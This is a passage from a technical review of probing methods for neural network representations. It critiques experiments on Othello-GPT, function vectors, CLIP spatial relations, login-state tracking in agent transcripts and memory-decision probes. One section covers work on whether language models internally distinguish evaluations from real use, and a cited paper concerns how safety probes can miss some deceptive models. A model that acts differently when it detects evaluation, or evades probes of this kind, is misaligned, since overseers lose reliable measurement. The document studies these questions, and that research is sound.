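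A widening gap would be more informative when the random labels are attached to words, because memorising them then improves accuracy on held-out text. It would mean that the added capacity helped the real task more than it helped memorising, so memorising alone could not explain the gain. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, the gap narrowed from 26.0 points with the linear probe to 4.5 with the MLP.

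Neither the width sweep nor the shuffle can show what information the robot probe uses. A camera image of a fruit halfway to a plate already shows how far the task has progressed. To test whether the observations alone were enough, the researchers trained one linear probe on the network's hidden states and another on the raw observations, using 50 demonstrations of a single task. On 100 demonstrations from outside the training distribution, the hidden-state probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.807, while the raw-observation probe scored −2,627.7. They infer that the network's representation makes progress readable. That is fair for a linear probe, but an $R^2$ so far below zero means the fit has broken down, with predictions far outside the range from 0 to 1. The score doesn't show that the images lack the information, and a small image-recognition network might well find it.

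In a more revealing test, the researchers replaced the object named in the instruction, for example "pear" with "apple", and left the images unchanged. The first-layer linear probe, which had an $R^2$ of 0.95 on ordinary demonstrations, gave almost the same output as before. They conclude that it probably relies on vision alone. When they retrained at layer 10 with swapped instructions included, the probe did respond to the change, but its $R^2$ on ordinary demonstrations was only 0.33. They had labelled every swapped example as having made no progress, so this probe may partly detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene.

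When the researchers swapped the fruit in the instruction and let the network act, the robot reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. This complicates the verdict on the original probe, because a probe that ignores the new word may be accurately tracking the task the robot is carrying out.

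## Failed decoding checked with larger probes and other reading positions

A probe can score low on a property that the network represents, either because the probe is too simple to extract it or because the information sits at another layer or token position. Researchers test the first explanation by training a larger probe and the second by reading from other layers or positions. In the experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers trained a larger probe.

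### Othello-GPT and its labels

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network has eight layers and 512 numbers per hidden state. It was never given a board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

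The linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27% on a copy of the network with random weights. An MLP with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%. The MLP's extra capacity does not explain this drop by itself. In the seventh layer, switching from a linear probe to the MLP lowered the error by 20.5 points on the trained network but only 2.5 on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

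In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda pointed out that the result could also arise if the network stored simpler features linearly and the MLP probe computed the colours from them. The simpler feature turned out to be whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared the probes layer by layer. The table gives each probe's best accuracy.

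| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Baldwin later found, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, that a linear probe could also read whose turn it was, with over 99% accuracy. Both inputs to the XOR that gives a disc's colour were therefore linearly decodable, and the MLP only had to combine them. Nanda also got a linear probe to decode colour almost perfectly by training it on odd-numbered moves alone, or on even-numbered ones alone. Within each half, the same player is almost always to move, so "black" and "mine" become nearly the same label.

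Even experiments that changed the hidden states had not separated the two explanations. Li and colleagues edited a hidden state until the MLP predicted a different disc, and the network's moves then matched the edited board. Nanda had taken this as moderate evidence for a nonlinear code. But at any given move, turning a disc from black to white also turns it from one player's to the other's, so the edit works under either explanation. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector taken from the linear probe. The network then averaged 0.10 errors per edited board, compared with 0.12 for the MLP-based edits and 2.72 without any edit.

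A gap between a linear probe and an MLP thus shows that the labels, as the researcher wrote them, are not linearly readable. The network may still have a linear code for closely related labels, and a larger probe will not reveal which ones. Here the answer came from looking at individual neurons, some of which responded to opposite colours on alternate moves. (The finding that such networks track the board has held up. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from models as different as GPT-2, T5 and Qwen2.5.)

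### Function vectors that work where decoders fail

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran into failed decoding while studying function vectors. A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task without being shown examples of it. To build one, Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts that included worked examples, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts that did not:

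$$\mathrm{FV}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{without}}\big].$$

Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ steers the model towards the task. The twelve tasks included naming a country's capital, forming a past tense and giving a word's first letter. With six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters), that made 72 task-model pairs.

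The decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own last normalisation step and output matrix to an intermediate hidden state, as if that state were the final one. This scores every token in the vocabulary without any training. Nadaf called a task decodable if the first token of the right answer ranked in the top ten in more than 10% of cases at the best layer, and steerable if the vector produced the right answer in more than 10% of cases.

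Nadaf expected to find tasks that were decodable but not steerable. He found three of those, and ten that were steerable but not decodable. On the base Llama model, for instance, steering produced the right capital with an accuracy of 0.880, while the logit lens's accuracy never exceeded 0.056.

Part of this gap probably arises because steering counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, whereas the lens checks only the very next token. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and its best score for capitals on base Llama was still 0.078. At the last layer the lens is essentially the model's own next-token prediction, so a model about to name the capital should score highly there. The most likely explanations are that the capital came a token or more later, or that the lens was checking for a differently encoded version of it. In the first-letter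 task, an output can also contain the right letter by accident, for example by repeating the word.

Nadaf's check for a weak decoder began with a tuned lens, which adjusts the hidden state before the output matrix reads it:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell.$$

This tuned lens rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state separately, and is trained to make the result resemble the final layer's hidden state. It closed only one of 14 gaps, and that one barely, raising the score from 0.047 to 0.128. (The count is 14 rather than ten apparently because this test scores a sentiment task differently.) The lens's limited adjustment makes its failure weaker evidence, not stronger as Nadaf argues. Because it cannot mix one number with another, it would miss an answer that the network had stored along a rotated set of directions.

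### The larger decoder and its unseen inputs

The next decoder was an MLP with 1,024 hidden units and an output for every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf trained 1,272 of these probes, one for each task and model at every second layer, and matched each with a second probe trained on random labels. Every input word appeared in eight differently phrased prompts, and Nadaf kept all eight together in either the training or the test data so that a probe couldn't memorise that France goes with Paris in one phrasing and then score on another.

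The table lists the ten cases where steering worked but the logit lens failed. The last three columns show how often the right token was in the decoder's top ten. The MLP counted as a success if it reached 0.10 and beat its random-label control by at least 0.05.

| Model | Task | Steering | Logit lens | MLP | MLP, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | Capital | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
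| Llama, base | Category of a thing | 0.40 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Llama, tuned | First letter | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| Gemma, tuned | First letter | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Mistral, tuned | Capital | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |
| Llama, base | First letter | 0.46 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Llama, base | Colour of an object | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 |
| Gemma, tuned | Colour of an object | 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
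| Mistral, tuned | Colour of an object | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| Mistral, tuned | Synonym | 0.44 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

The MLP decoded the answer in the top five rows but not in the bottom five. Nadaf concludes that the models encode the answer nonlinearly in the top five, and that none of the decoders tried could recover it in the bottom five.

The results don't support the word "nonlinearly", because none of the decoders was an ordinary trained linear probe. The logit lens has no adjustable weights and the tuned lens can only rescale and shift, so the MLP may have done better by finding a linear code that the output matrix does not read. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has the same problem. It defines a "probe gap" as an MLP's accuracy minus the logit lens's, and takes a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. In both studies, a linear probe trained on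 the same labels would settle whether the encoding is linear.

The successes also differ in strength. Gemma scored 0.912 on first letters, far above the 0.346 of its random-label control. Mistral's result on capitals is much weaker. Its test set was a fifth of the 90 countries, or 18 countries and 144 prompts. The score of 0.118 therefore means 17 correct prompts, which could come from as few as three countries. That score is also the best from 16 layers.

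Most of the five failures are weak evidence about the models. The colour task has only about eight possible answers, so a decoder that may name ten tokens can list nearly all of them without using any information about the object. Its score on four of the six models, 0.882, is 15 out of 17 test objects, which such a list would get if two of the objects had rare colours. The random-label control showed that this high score was meaningless. But because guessing already scores near the maximum, the MLP could hardly have beaten that control even if it had decoded every colour correctly. The MLP test is negative even on base Gemma, where the logit lens finds the colour with an accuracy of 0.729. Scoring only the decoder's top choice would have been a fairer test.

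Of the 591 probes that fitted their training data (a top-ten score of at least 0.95), 165 generalised to unseen inputs and 426 had only memorised. Without the split by input, those 426 probes (72%) would have looked like successes, which is a strong argument for splitting this way. Nadaf's cut-offs, at least 0.50 for generalising and below 0.10 for memorising, leave scores from 0.10 to 0.50 in neither group, yet the groups add up to 591, so at least one cut-off was probably looser than stated.

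However, a probe can also fail this test because the correct answer was missing from its training data. If "go" is in the test set, "went" was probably never a correct answer in training, and a probe that learns its output weights from scratch cannot learn when to output it. This would explain why the MLP scored 0.000 on past tenses in all four Gemma and Mistral models, where the logit lens scored between 0.667 and 1.000. The MLP did best on tasks in which many inputs share a few answers. The synonym task is not one of them, so the failure in the last row of the table is also weak evidence. The logit lens had also come within 0.01 of the threshold there. First letters on base Llama is the only failure on a task that the MLP could be expected to learn, since the same kind of probe did well on that task in other models.

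Nadaf writes that a stronger decoder can only recover more. This is true of the best attainable score when the stronger decoder's family of functions contains the weaker one's, but this MLP's family does not contain the logit lens. The MLP in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* adds a learned correction $f_\theta(h)$ to the hidden state and then applies the model's own output matrix, so its family includes the logit lens as the case where the correction is zero. It can also output answers that were not in its training data.

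Nadaf acknowledges that a larger MLP, a probe with attention or much longer training might still decode the remaining cases. No finite series of decoders can rule this out, but more capacity may not help. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which the signal depends on the input through a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. A large probe could then fit its training examples perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new ones.

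### Spatial words in CLIP

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* varies both the size of the probe and the position it reads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP's text encoder has 12 layers and uses the hidden state at the end of the caption as a summary of the whole caption. The study tests whether that summary records spatial relations such as "on" and "beneath".

The captions consist of up to five simple sentences, such as "A cup is on a table." The researchers trained a probe to name one relation in each caption, out of 16. They then replaced that relation in held-out captions, say "on" with "beneath", and checked whether the probe gave the new answer. Their score, EICS (Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability), is

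$$\mathrm{EICS} = \Pr\big[f(h(\tilde{x})) = \tilde{y}\big] - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited caption, $\tilde{y}$ the new relation and $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of possible answers. Guessing scores zero, and a perfect probe scores 0.938. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs in the caption.

| Input to the probe | Logistic regression | MLP |
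|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | +0.045 | +0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 10 | +0.057 | +0.053 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | +0.066 | +0.086 |
| Bag of words | +0.359 | +0.218 |

At the last layer, the MLP adds only 0.020 to the linear probe's score and stays far below the bag of words. So the linear probe did not fail because the relations were in a nonlinear code that this MLP could read. The result at layer 2 strengthens this conclusion, because it shows that the MLP can extract relations from CLIP's hidden states when they are present. (*Refit the Probe* has a similar safeguard, since its MLP gained nothing on models trained with one kind of label but scored 0.969 on models trained with another.) The editing doesn't explain the low score either, because even on unedited captions the linear probe on CLIP was right only 24% of the time, averaged over five splits of the data, compared with 63% for the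 bag of words.

The researchers note, without explaining it, that the MLP did worse than logistic regression on the word counts. This is probably because the task suits a simple probe. Logistic regression needs little more than a large weight from the word "beneath" to the answer "beneath". The MLP has to learn this link through two hidden layers. It has about 1,200 captions, and setting aside a fifth of them to decide when to stop training leaves around 60 per relation. With so many weights, it can also fit the training captions by combining nouns that tend to go with certain relations. The nouns stay the same when the relation changes, so a probe that relies on them keeps giving the old answer.

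CLIP's summary reaches about a fifth of the bag-of-words score when both are probed with logistic regression, and about two fifths when both are probed with an MLP. The gap appears with either probe, but its size depends on which one is used.

Moving the probe made a much bigger difference than enlarging it. When the researchers read the hidden states at the relation word, EICS rose to +0.930, almost the maximum, compared with an average of +0.070 at the end-of-caption position over the same five splits. This rules out the idea that CLIP's text encoder fails to register the word at all.

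This result does not show that CLIP understands the relation. The researchers point out that a probe at that position may simply be recognising the word, and that colour words reach their maximum in the same way. They tested for structure separately by swapping the objects, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat", a change that a bag of words cannot detect. A probe on CLIP's summary distinguished the two orders with an accuracy of only 0.574, and some of that may come from one order being more plausible than the other.

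Reading at the relation word also reveals which relation the probe has to identify. A caption may contain five relations, and nothing in it marks the right one. The probes on the summary and on the bag of words don't get this information, which is probably why even the bag of words falls well short of the maximum. When the researchers cut each caption down to the edited sentence, the bag of words reached the maximum, +0.938, and CLIP's summary rose to +0.487. Much of the original failure therefore came from squeezing several sentences into one vector without indicating which relation mattered. But even with a single relation in the caption, the summary scored just over half as high as the bag of words.

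### The last token or an average over all of them

The end of a caption or prompt is a convenient place to read because, in these models, it is the only position that can draw on the whole text. The usual alternative is to average over every token. Averaging raised CLIP's score only from +0.070 to +0.093 for the five-sentence captions, but from +0.487 to +0.702 for single sentences, presumably because the relation word makes up a larger share of a shorter text.

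Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, faced the same choice when they tested whether six language models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, by Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair shared a task but differed in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired prompts' last-token hidden states to get a direction, and scored prompts by their position along it. They compared 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Every model had at least one layer where the AUROC exceeded 0.7.

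In Nemotron, a model with 49 billion parameters, this worked only in the earliest layers, where the AUROC was about 0.8. It was close to chance in the rest, whereas the other five models did best in deeper layers. Heidari and colleagues therefore also averaged Nemotron's score over all the tokens in the prompt. The averaged scores separated the two sets of prompts from the middle layers onward, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means that they mostly ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

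The averaged result shows that activations in Nemotron's later layers differed between the two sets, even though the score at the last token was at chance. It is much weaker evidence that those layers represent being evaluated. A direction with that meaning should point the same way on every benchmark, but Heidari and colleagues report that the orientation they had calibrated on two other benchmarks reversed on MASK. MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length. The researchers argue that the direction is unlikely to capture such differences because they built it from matched pairs. But the matching doesn't control the test prompts, which can still differ along the direction for unrelated reasons.

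To control for this, they replaced the direction with random ones, which stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer in all six models, but they ran this control only on the last token. An average over all tokens retains more of a prompt's general vocabulary and format, so random directions might separate the two sets better there. They also did not report averaged scores for the other five models, which would show whether the reversal is specific to Nemotron. They leave a systematic comparison of readouts, and any test of nonlinear probes, to future work. Testing the random directions with the same averaging would be a good first step, since it would take little compute and would show how much of the gap between 0.3 and chance is specific to the direction they built.

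## Agent transcripts: reading login state and memory decisions

A language model working as an agent repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, while a transcript records every step. Some facts about the session, such as whether an account is locked, depend on the whole sequence of events and may not be stated anywhere in the text. Two experiments from 2026 trained probes to read such facts. One compared its probe with the best possible reader that ignores the order of events. The other varied both the size of the probe and the text the network received.

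### A login session with six states

The first experiment used about 4,000 invented sessions on a site with a login page. Users may always read but must log in to write. Three failed attempts lock the account for good, and logging out resets the failure count to zero. A session is in one of six states: logged in, logged out with zero, one or two failures, locked, or "rule broken", which is permanent. Tracking the rules takes at least six states, because for any two of these states some continuation is legal in one and breaks a rule in the other. For example, another login attempt is legal after two failures but breaks a rule after three.

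The login state never appears in the transcript. The third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader can tell that the account is locked only by counting the failed attempts. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read the sessions without acting in them. At each new event, a linear probe predicted the state from the model's activations. No session appeared in both the training and the test data.

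The probe was right 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state gives about 20%, and a text-only classifier, which worked from the transcript's word counts, reached 76.9%. Word counts do well because the events alone often settle the state, whatever their order. Sometimes they don't, as in these examples:

| Events, in order | Final state |
|---|---|
| fail, fail, log in, log out | Logged out, zero failures |
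| log in, log out, fail, fail | Logged out, two failures |
| fail, log in, log out, fail, fail | Logged out, two failures |
| log in, log out, fail, fail, fail | Locked |

The top two rows contain the same events, and so do the bottom two.

### A ceiling for readers that ignore order

The experimenter scored these ambiguous positions separately. The probe was right on 80.8% of them and the word-count classifier on 53%. No method that uses only which events occurred, and how often, could exceed 60.4%.

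Such a ceiling follows from simple counting. A reader that ignores order must give the same answer every time it meets the same tally of events, so its best answer is the state that most often goes with that tally. If a tally occurs ten times, six times in a locked session and four times after two failures, the reader can get at most six right. Over all tallies $b$ and states $s$, the highest possible accuracy is

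$$C = \sum_b \Pr(b)\,\max_s \Pr(s \mid b).$$

The formula does not depend on the reader's form or size, so it holds for a linear probe, a huge MLP or a person working by hand. With accuracy as the score, it gives the value of $S(F, r)$ for a restricted aperture $r$ when $F$ contains every function. An ordinary baseline gives the score of only one trained classifier, and a better classifier might close the gap. Here, the word-count classifier scored 7 points below the maximum the event tally allows. The probe leads that classifier by 28 points, and no reader of the events that ignores their order could close about 20 of them.

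The ceiling no longer applies once the reader has any additional information. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, researchers treat an example as hard if a classifier cannot answer it from the second sentence alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that adding a single word from the first sentence was enough to solve 15% of these hard examples.

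For the login probe, the obvious item to add to the tally is the latest login event, which the hidden state could easily contain. In the top two rows of the examples, that event determines the answer, since a session that ends with a logout has zero failures. A reader with the tally and the latest event would therefore beat 60.4% without following the session from step to step. The probe's 80.8% score shows that the activations contain information about order, but that information could be quite shallow, so the score doesn't establish the experimenter's conclusion that the model follows events as they unfold. Applying the same formula to the same transcripts, with the latest event added to each tally, would give a new ceiling. If 80.8% were above that ceiling, it would be much better evidence of tracking.

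### Checks on the probe's success

The experimenter also ran the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Accuracy was much lower and fell further with depth, so the probe and the network's architecture cannot produce the result without training. The same check gave a very different result in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows language models through training. Its probes on tasks about pairs of numbers scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the first training step. According to the paper, the test pairs were new combinations of numbers already used to train the probe, so the probe could learn a value for each number from its token.

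Another check used random labels that depended only on how a transcript was phrased, just as Hewitt and Liang's depended only on the word. Probes on early layers scored well on these labels, so part of their success on the real task could have come from recognising templates. The experimenter therefore moved the later analyses from layer 4, where accuracy was highest, to layer 18, where accuracy was somewhat lower but easier to attribute to the login state. The main findings also held on a second set of transcripts with different wording and the rules stated at the start.

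### Whether the model counts failed logins

The probe identified "zero failures" and "logged in" about 96% of the time, but "two failures" only 70% of the time, mostly because it confused that state with "locked". When it chose between only those two states at the ambiguous positions, it was right 50.8% of the time. No layer did meaningfully better, and stating the rules in the prompt raised the score only to 56%. The experimenter concludes that the count is "genuinely not stored".

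Taken literally, that claim is almost certainly false, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last hidden state almost surely determines the whole prompt. It makes sense only as a claim about usable information, and all the evidence for it comes from linear probes.

Even a linear probe might do better with different training data. The total number of failures helps separate the two states at most positions, so a probe trained on all positions is likely to rely on it. In the bottom two rows of the examples, the total is three in both sessions, so a rule based on it gives both the same answer. Such a rule would be right about half the time in these cases, even if the activations also held a fainter signal for failures since the last logout. Retraining the linear probe on ambiguous positions alone, with only these two labels, would be an easy way to test this.

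A larger probe could also change the conclusion, as an MLP did for half of the cases that Nadaf's simpler decoders had missed. If an MLP failed on the login count, as one did on CLIP's spatial words in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, the experimenter's claim would be much stronger. If the MLP succeeded, the result would be harder to interpret, because the MLP might do the counting itself from separate traces of recent failures and logouts. The experimenter could credit the network with a count only if the MLP did clearly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and better on the real labels than on the template labels.

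A larger probe would not help if the model had not yet computed the count. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this possibility with stories about objects that move between seven boxes. Each story ends with a query such as "Box 1 contains the", and linear probes read the hidden state of the last word. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached an accuracy near 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Probes for which box held each object stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Tang and colleagues also failed to decode a box's updated contents from the phrase describing the change. They conclude that the model keeps no running record and gathers the relevant facts once the query appears.

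Qwen2.5-1.5B was not asked about failed logins, so it may not have needed to count them. An experimenter could add "Is the account locked?" to each transcript and probe at the end of the question. That would test whether the model can compute the count when a question requires it, not whether it keeps a count throughout the transcript.

Some evidence suggests that this model can represent a count on request. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B how often a word appeared in a list. With ten repetitions the model answered 8, yet a linear probe on layers 22 to 26 predicted the number of repetitions with an $R^2$ of 0.964 to 0.990. But the probe had only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions each, and every extra repetition made the list one word longer, so the probe may have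 been decoding the list's length. Counting login failures since the last logout is harder, because filler lengthens the transcript without adding to the count and a logout resets it.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found readable counts of identical items in six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Rounded to a whole number, the linear readout in early layers matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. Changing the hidden state at the final token along the count direction left the answer unchanged at almost every layer they tried. In three of the models, shifting the hidden states along that direction across the items' positions did change the answer. At least in those models, the count that affects the answer seems to be spread over many positions, so a probe on one position could miss it. However, a probe that reads every position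 has access to all the events, so it could count them even if the network doesn't.

In the login experiment, the probe recognised "two failures" 82% of the time right after the latest failed attempt. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to as little as 10% after five to eight. Accuracy for "locked" rose from 59% to as much as 96%. This looks like a belief forming in the model, and the experimenter interprets it as the model growing more certain that the account is locked.

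The probe's training data could produce the same pattern. Any further login attempt ends the two-failure state. No legal action ends the locked state, so it probably lasts longer on average, and long waits since the last attempt would then be more common in locked sessions. A probe that can't decode the failure count but can decode the time since the last attempt would learn to predict "locked" after a long wait. Balancing the two states at each waiting time in the training data would show whether any drift remains.

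### What split-half agreement measures

When the probe labels "two failures" as "locked", the network may store a wrong count, or it may store no count and the error may come from the probe. To distinguish these, the experimenter trained two new probes on separate halves of the training sessions and compared their predictions where the original probe had been wrong. If the network stored a wrong count, both probes should give the same prediction. Their predictions matched in only 33.8% of these cases. Across all 29 types of state confusion, the highest match rate was 62.3%. The experimenter took this as proof that the errors came from the probe.

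Low agreement is good evidence against a clear, consistently encoded wrong count that these probes can read. It is not evidence that the correct count is missing, as a simple model shows. Suppose there are two possible states. Each half-probe gives the correct one a score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and picks it if the score is positive. The original probe uses the average of the two scores. That average can't be negative when both scores are positive, so whenever the original is wrong, the halves can agree only by both being wrong. The chance of this is

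$$\Pr(\text{halves agree} \mid \text{original wrong}) = \frac{\Phi(-m)^2}{\Phi(-\sqrt{2}\,m)},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $x$. With no information about the state, $m = 0$ and the halves agree 50% of the time. With $m = 0.85$, each half-probe is right 80% of the time, the original is right 89% of the time, and agreement on its errors falls to 34%.

Split-half agreement of 33.8% can thus come from probes that read the correct state fairly well but make independent errors. It can also come from guessing, since two random guesses among three equally likely answers agree a third of the time. In the login experiment, the 50.8% accuracy points to a missing signal, and the split-half figure adds little evidence. High agreement would also be ambiguous, because both probes could have learned to answer "locked" after a long wait. They would then agree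 on many errors even if the network held no wrong count.

Research on image classifiers supports a more modest use of the test. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree on new data nearly equals their error rate, so disagreement can estimate error without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that this depends on calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most. The login probe was probably badly calibrated on the distinction it got wrong, since its accuracy there was close to one half and it made those errors with 79% to 93% confidence.

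### Memory decisions, with and without a hint

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, tested whether a model's activations show, before it acts, that it needs to manage its memory. They changed the probe's capacity directly. The probes had two targets, compression (when the agent should condense older parts of the transcript) and recall (when it needs evidence that has already left the transcript). A language model labelled 72,912 decision points from 2,521 agent runs on 600 questions, so the probes predict the labelling model's judgement of what the agent needed.

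The probes read the final hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B at the last input token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The linear probe has one weight for each number and a constant, for a total of 4,097 parameters per target. The MLP has 256 hidden units and 1,049,089 parameters, about 256 times as many. Wang and colleagues trained each probe with and without a hint in the prompt about the number of tokens in the context. All decisions from one question stayed on the same side of each split. The scores are averages over five splits.

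| Target | Hint | Probe | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | No | Linear | 0.831 | 0.670 | 0.601 |
| Compression | No | MLP | 0.827 | 0.665 | 0.606 |
| Compression | Yes | Linear | **0.836** | **0.697** | 0.624 |
| Compression | Yes | MLP | 0.829 | 0.690 | **0.639** |
| Recall | No | Linear | 0.765 | 0.585 | 0.526 |
| Recall | No | MLP | 0.763 | 0.592 | 0.541 |
| Recall | Yes | Linear | 0.774 | **0.598** | 0.543 |
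| Recall | Yes | MLP | **0.780** | 0.597 | **0.558** |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends more than AUROC on how well a probe detects the rarer positive cases. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases at a single cut-off, which Wang and colleagues chose using validation data.

The best setting always includes the hint, but the best probe depends on the metric. For compression, the linear probe has the best AUROC and AUPRC, and the MLP has the best F1. For recall, the MLP has the best AUROC and F1, and the linear probe leads on AUPRC by 0.001. F1 alone would suggest that capacity helps, since the MLP scores higher in all four comparisons, but its AUROC is lower in three of the four. The MLP's higher F1 may come from a better ordering near the cut-off or from a cut-off that carries over better to new questions, and neither requires the activations to hold a nonlinear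 code.

All these differences are small compared with the variation between splits. For the linear probe without the hint, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.036 for compression and 0.067 for recall. Comparing probes within each split would remove some of that variation, but five splits are too few for a convincing result. Wang and colleagues note this limitation of the significance test they use elsewhere in the paper, which reverses the signs of the five differences in all 32 possible ways. The observed pattern and the pattern with every sign reversed always count as equally extreme, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. The table supports the view that a linear probe captures most of what this MLP captures, but it doesn't show which is better.

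The hint raises all twelve scores, by 0.002 to 0.033. Removing it changes the network's input as well as the probe's, so part of the effect may come from how the network processes the rest of the prompt. The modest drop shows that the probes weren't merely decoding the hint. Context length is still a possible explanation, because the network processes the whole transcript and can encode its length in other ways. A classifier given only the length and the number of turns reached an AUROC of 0.751 for compression, but only 0.552 for recall.

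In another comparison, Wang and colleagues restricted only the probe, replacing the last token's hidden state with an average over all tokens. The average is a vector of the same size, so the linear probe's capacity doesn't change. AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.712 for compression and from 0.765 to 0.696 for recall. The signal is therefore easier to read at the last token, where the model is about to act, than in an average over the transcript.

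Their context-length experiment again changed the network's input. They kept the system prompt and task description and added back only the latest interaction blocks, each made up of an agent message and the tool results that followed.

| Text given to the network | Share of full text | Compression, AUROC | Recall, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and task only | 8.8% | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| With the latest block | 17.7% | 0.746 | 0.725 |
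| With the latest two blocks | 26.0% | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| With the latest four blocks | 41.9% | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| Full transcript | 100% | 0.829 | 0.780 |

These results partly address a weakness that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's text-only baseline. That baseline, a classifier based on weighted word counts, scored 0.616 for compression and 0.610 for recall, but it used only the latest two blocks, while the main probes used activations computed from the full transcript. The two-block row provides a closer comparison, and the hidden states there still score about 0.15 higher on both targets.

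The top row raises a problem for the recall result. The task description stays the same throughout a run, so the network receives the same text at every decision, apart from any change in the hint. A probe on those activations can learn which tasks tend to need recall, but the activations contain almost no information about when the need arises. The probe still scored 0.717, compared with 0.780 for the full transcript. Much of the apparent signal of an immediate need may therefore reflect the kind of task.

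Wang and colleagues could measure this with the counting argument from the login experiment. A reader that knows only the task can do no better than rank decisions by the share of positive labels in their task. The AUROC of that ranking is therefore a ceiling for every such reader, whatever its capacity. A recall probe that beat this ceiling would have to be using something that changes during the run. If the ceiling were too high to be useful, they could instead compare positive and negative decisions only within the same run, where the task description doesn't distinguish them.

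## Removing directions from a representation and refitting the probe

The aperture controls so far have withheld text, token positions or layers. Researchers can also withhold part of a single hidden state by deleting directions from it. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the projection

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

measures how far $h$ extends along $w$ and subtracts exactly that much. Everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. If $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, that probe now gives the same output for every input.

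Researchers often run the rest of the network on $h'$ and measure its accuracy. They take a large drop as a sign that the network needed the property, and no drop as a sign that it didn't. Both inferences assume that the projection removed the property, and training a new probe on $h'$ tests that assumption.

### What a projection leaves behind

Suppose the property $S$ and an unrelated variable $N$ are each either 1 or −1, and the hidden state is $(3S+N,\ N)$. A least-squares probe for $S$ subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels $N$ and leaves $3S$, so its direction is $w = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$.

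| $S$ | $N$ | $h$ | $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 1 | −1 | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −1 | 1 | (−2, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | −1 | (−4, −1) | (−2.5, −2.5) |

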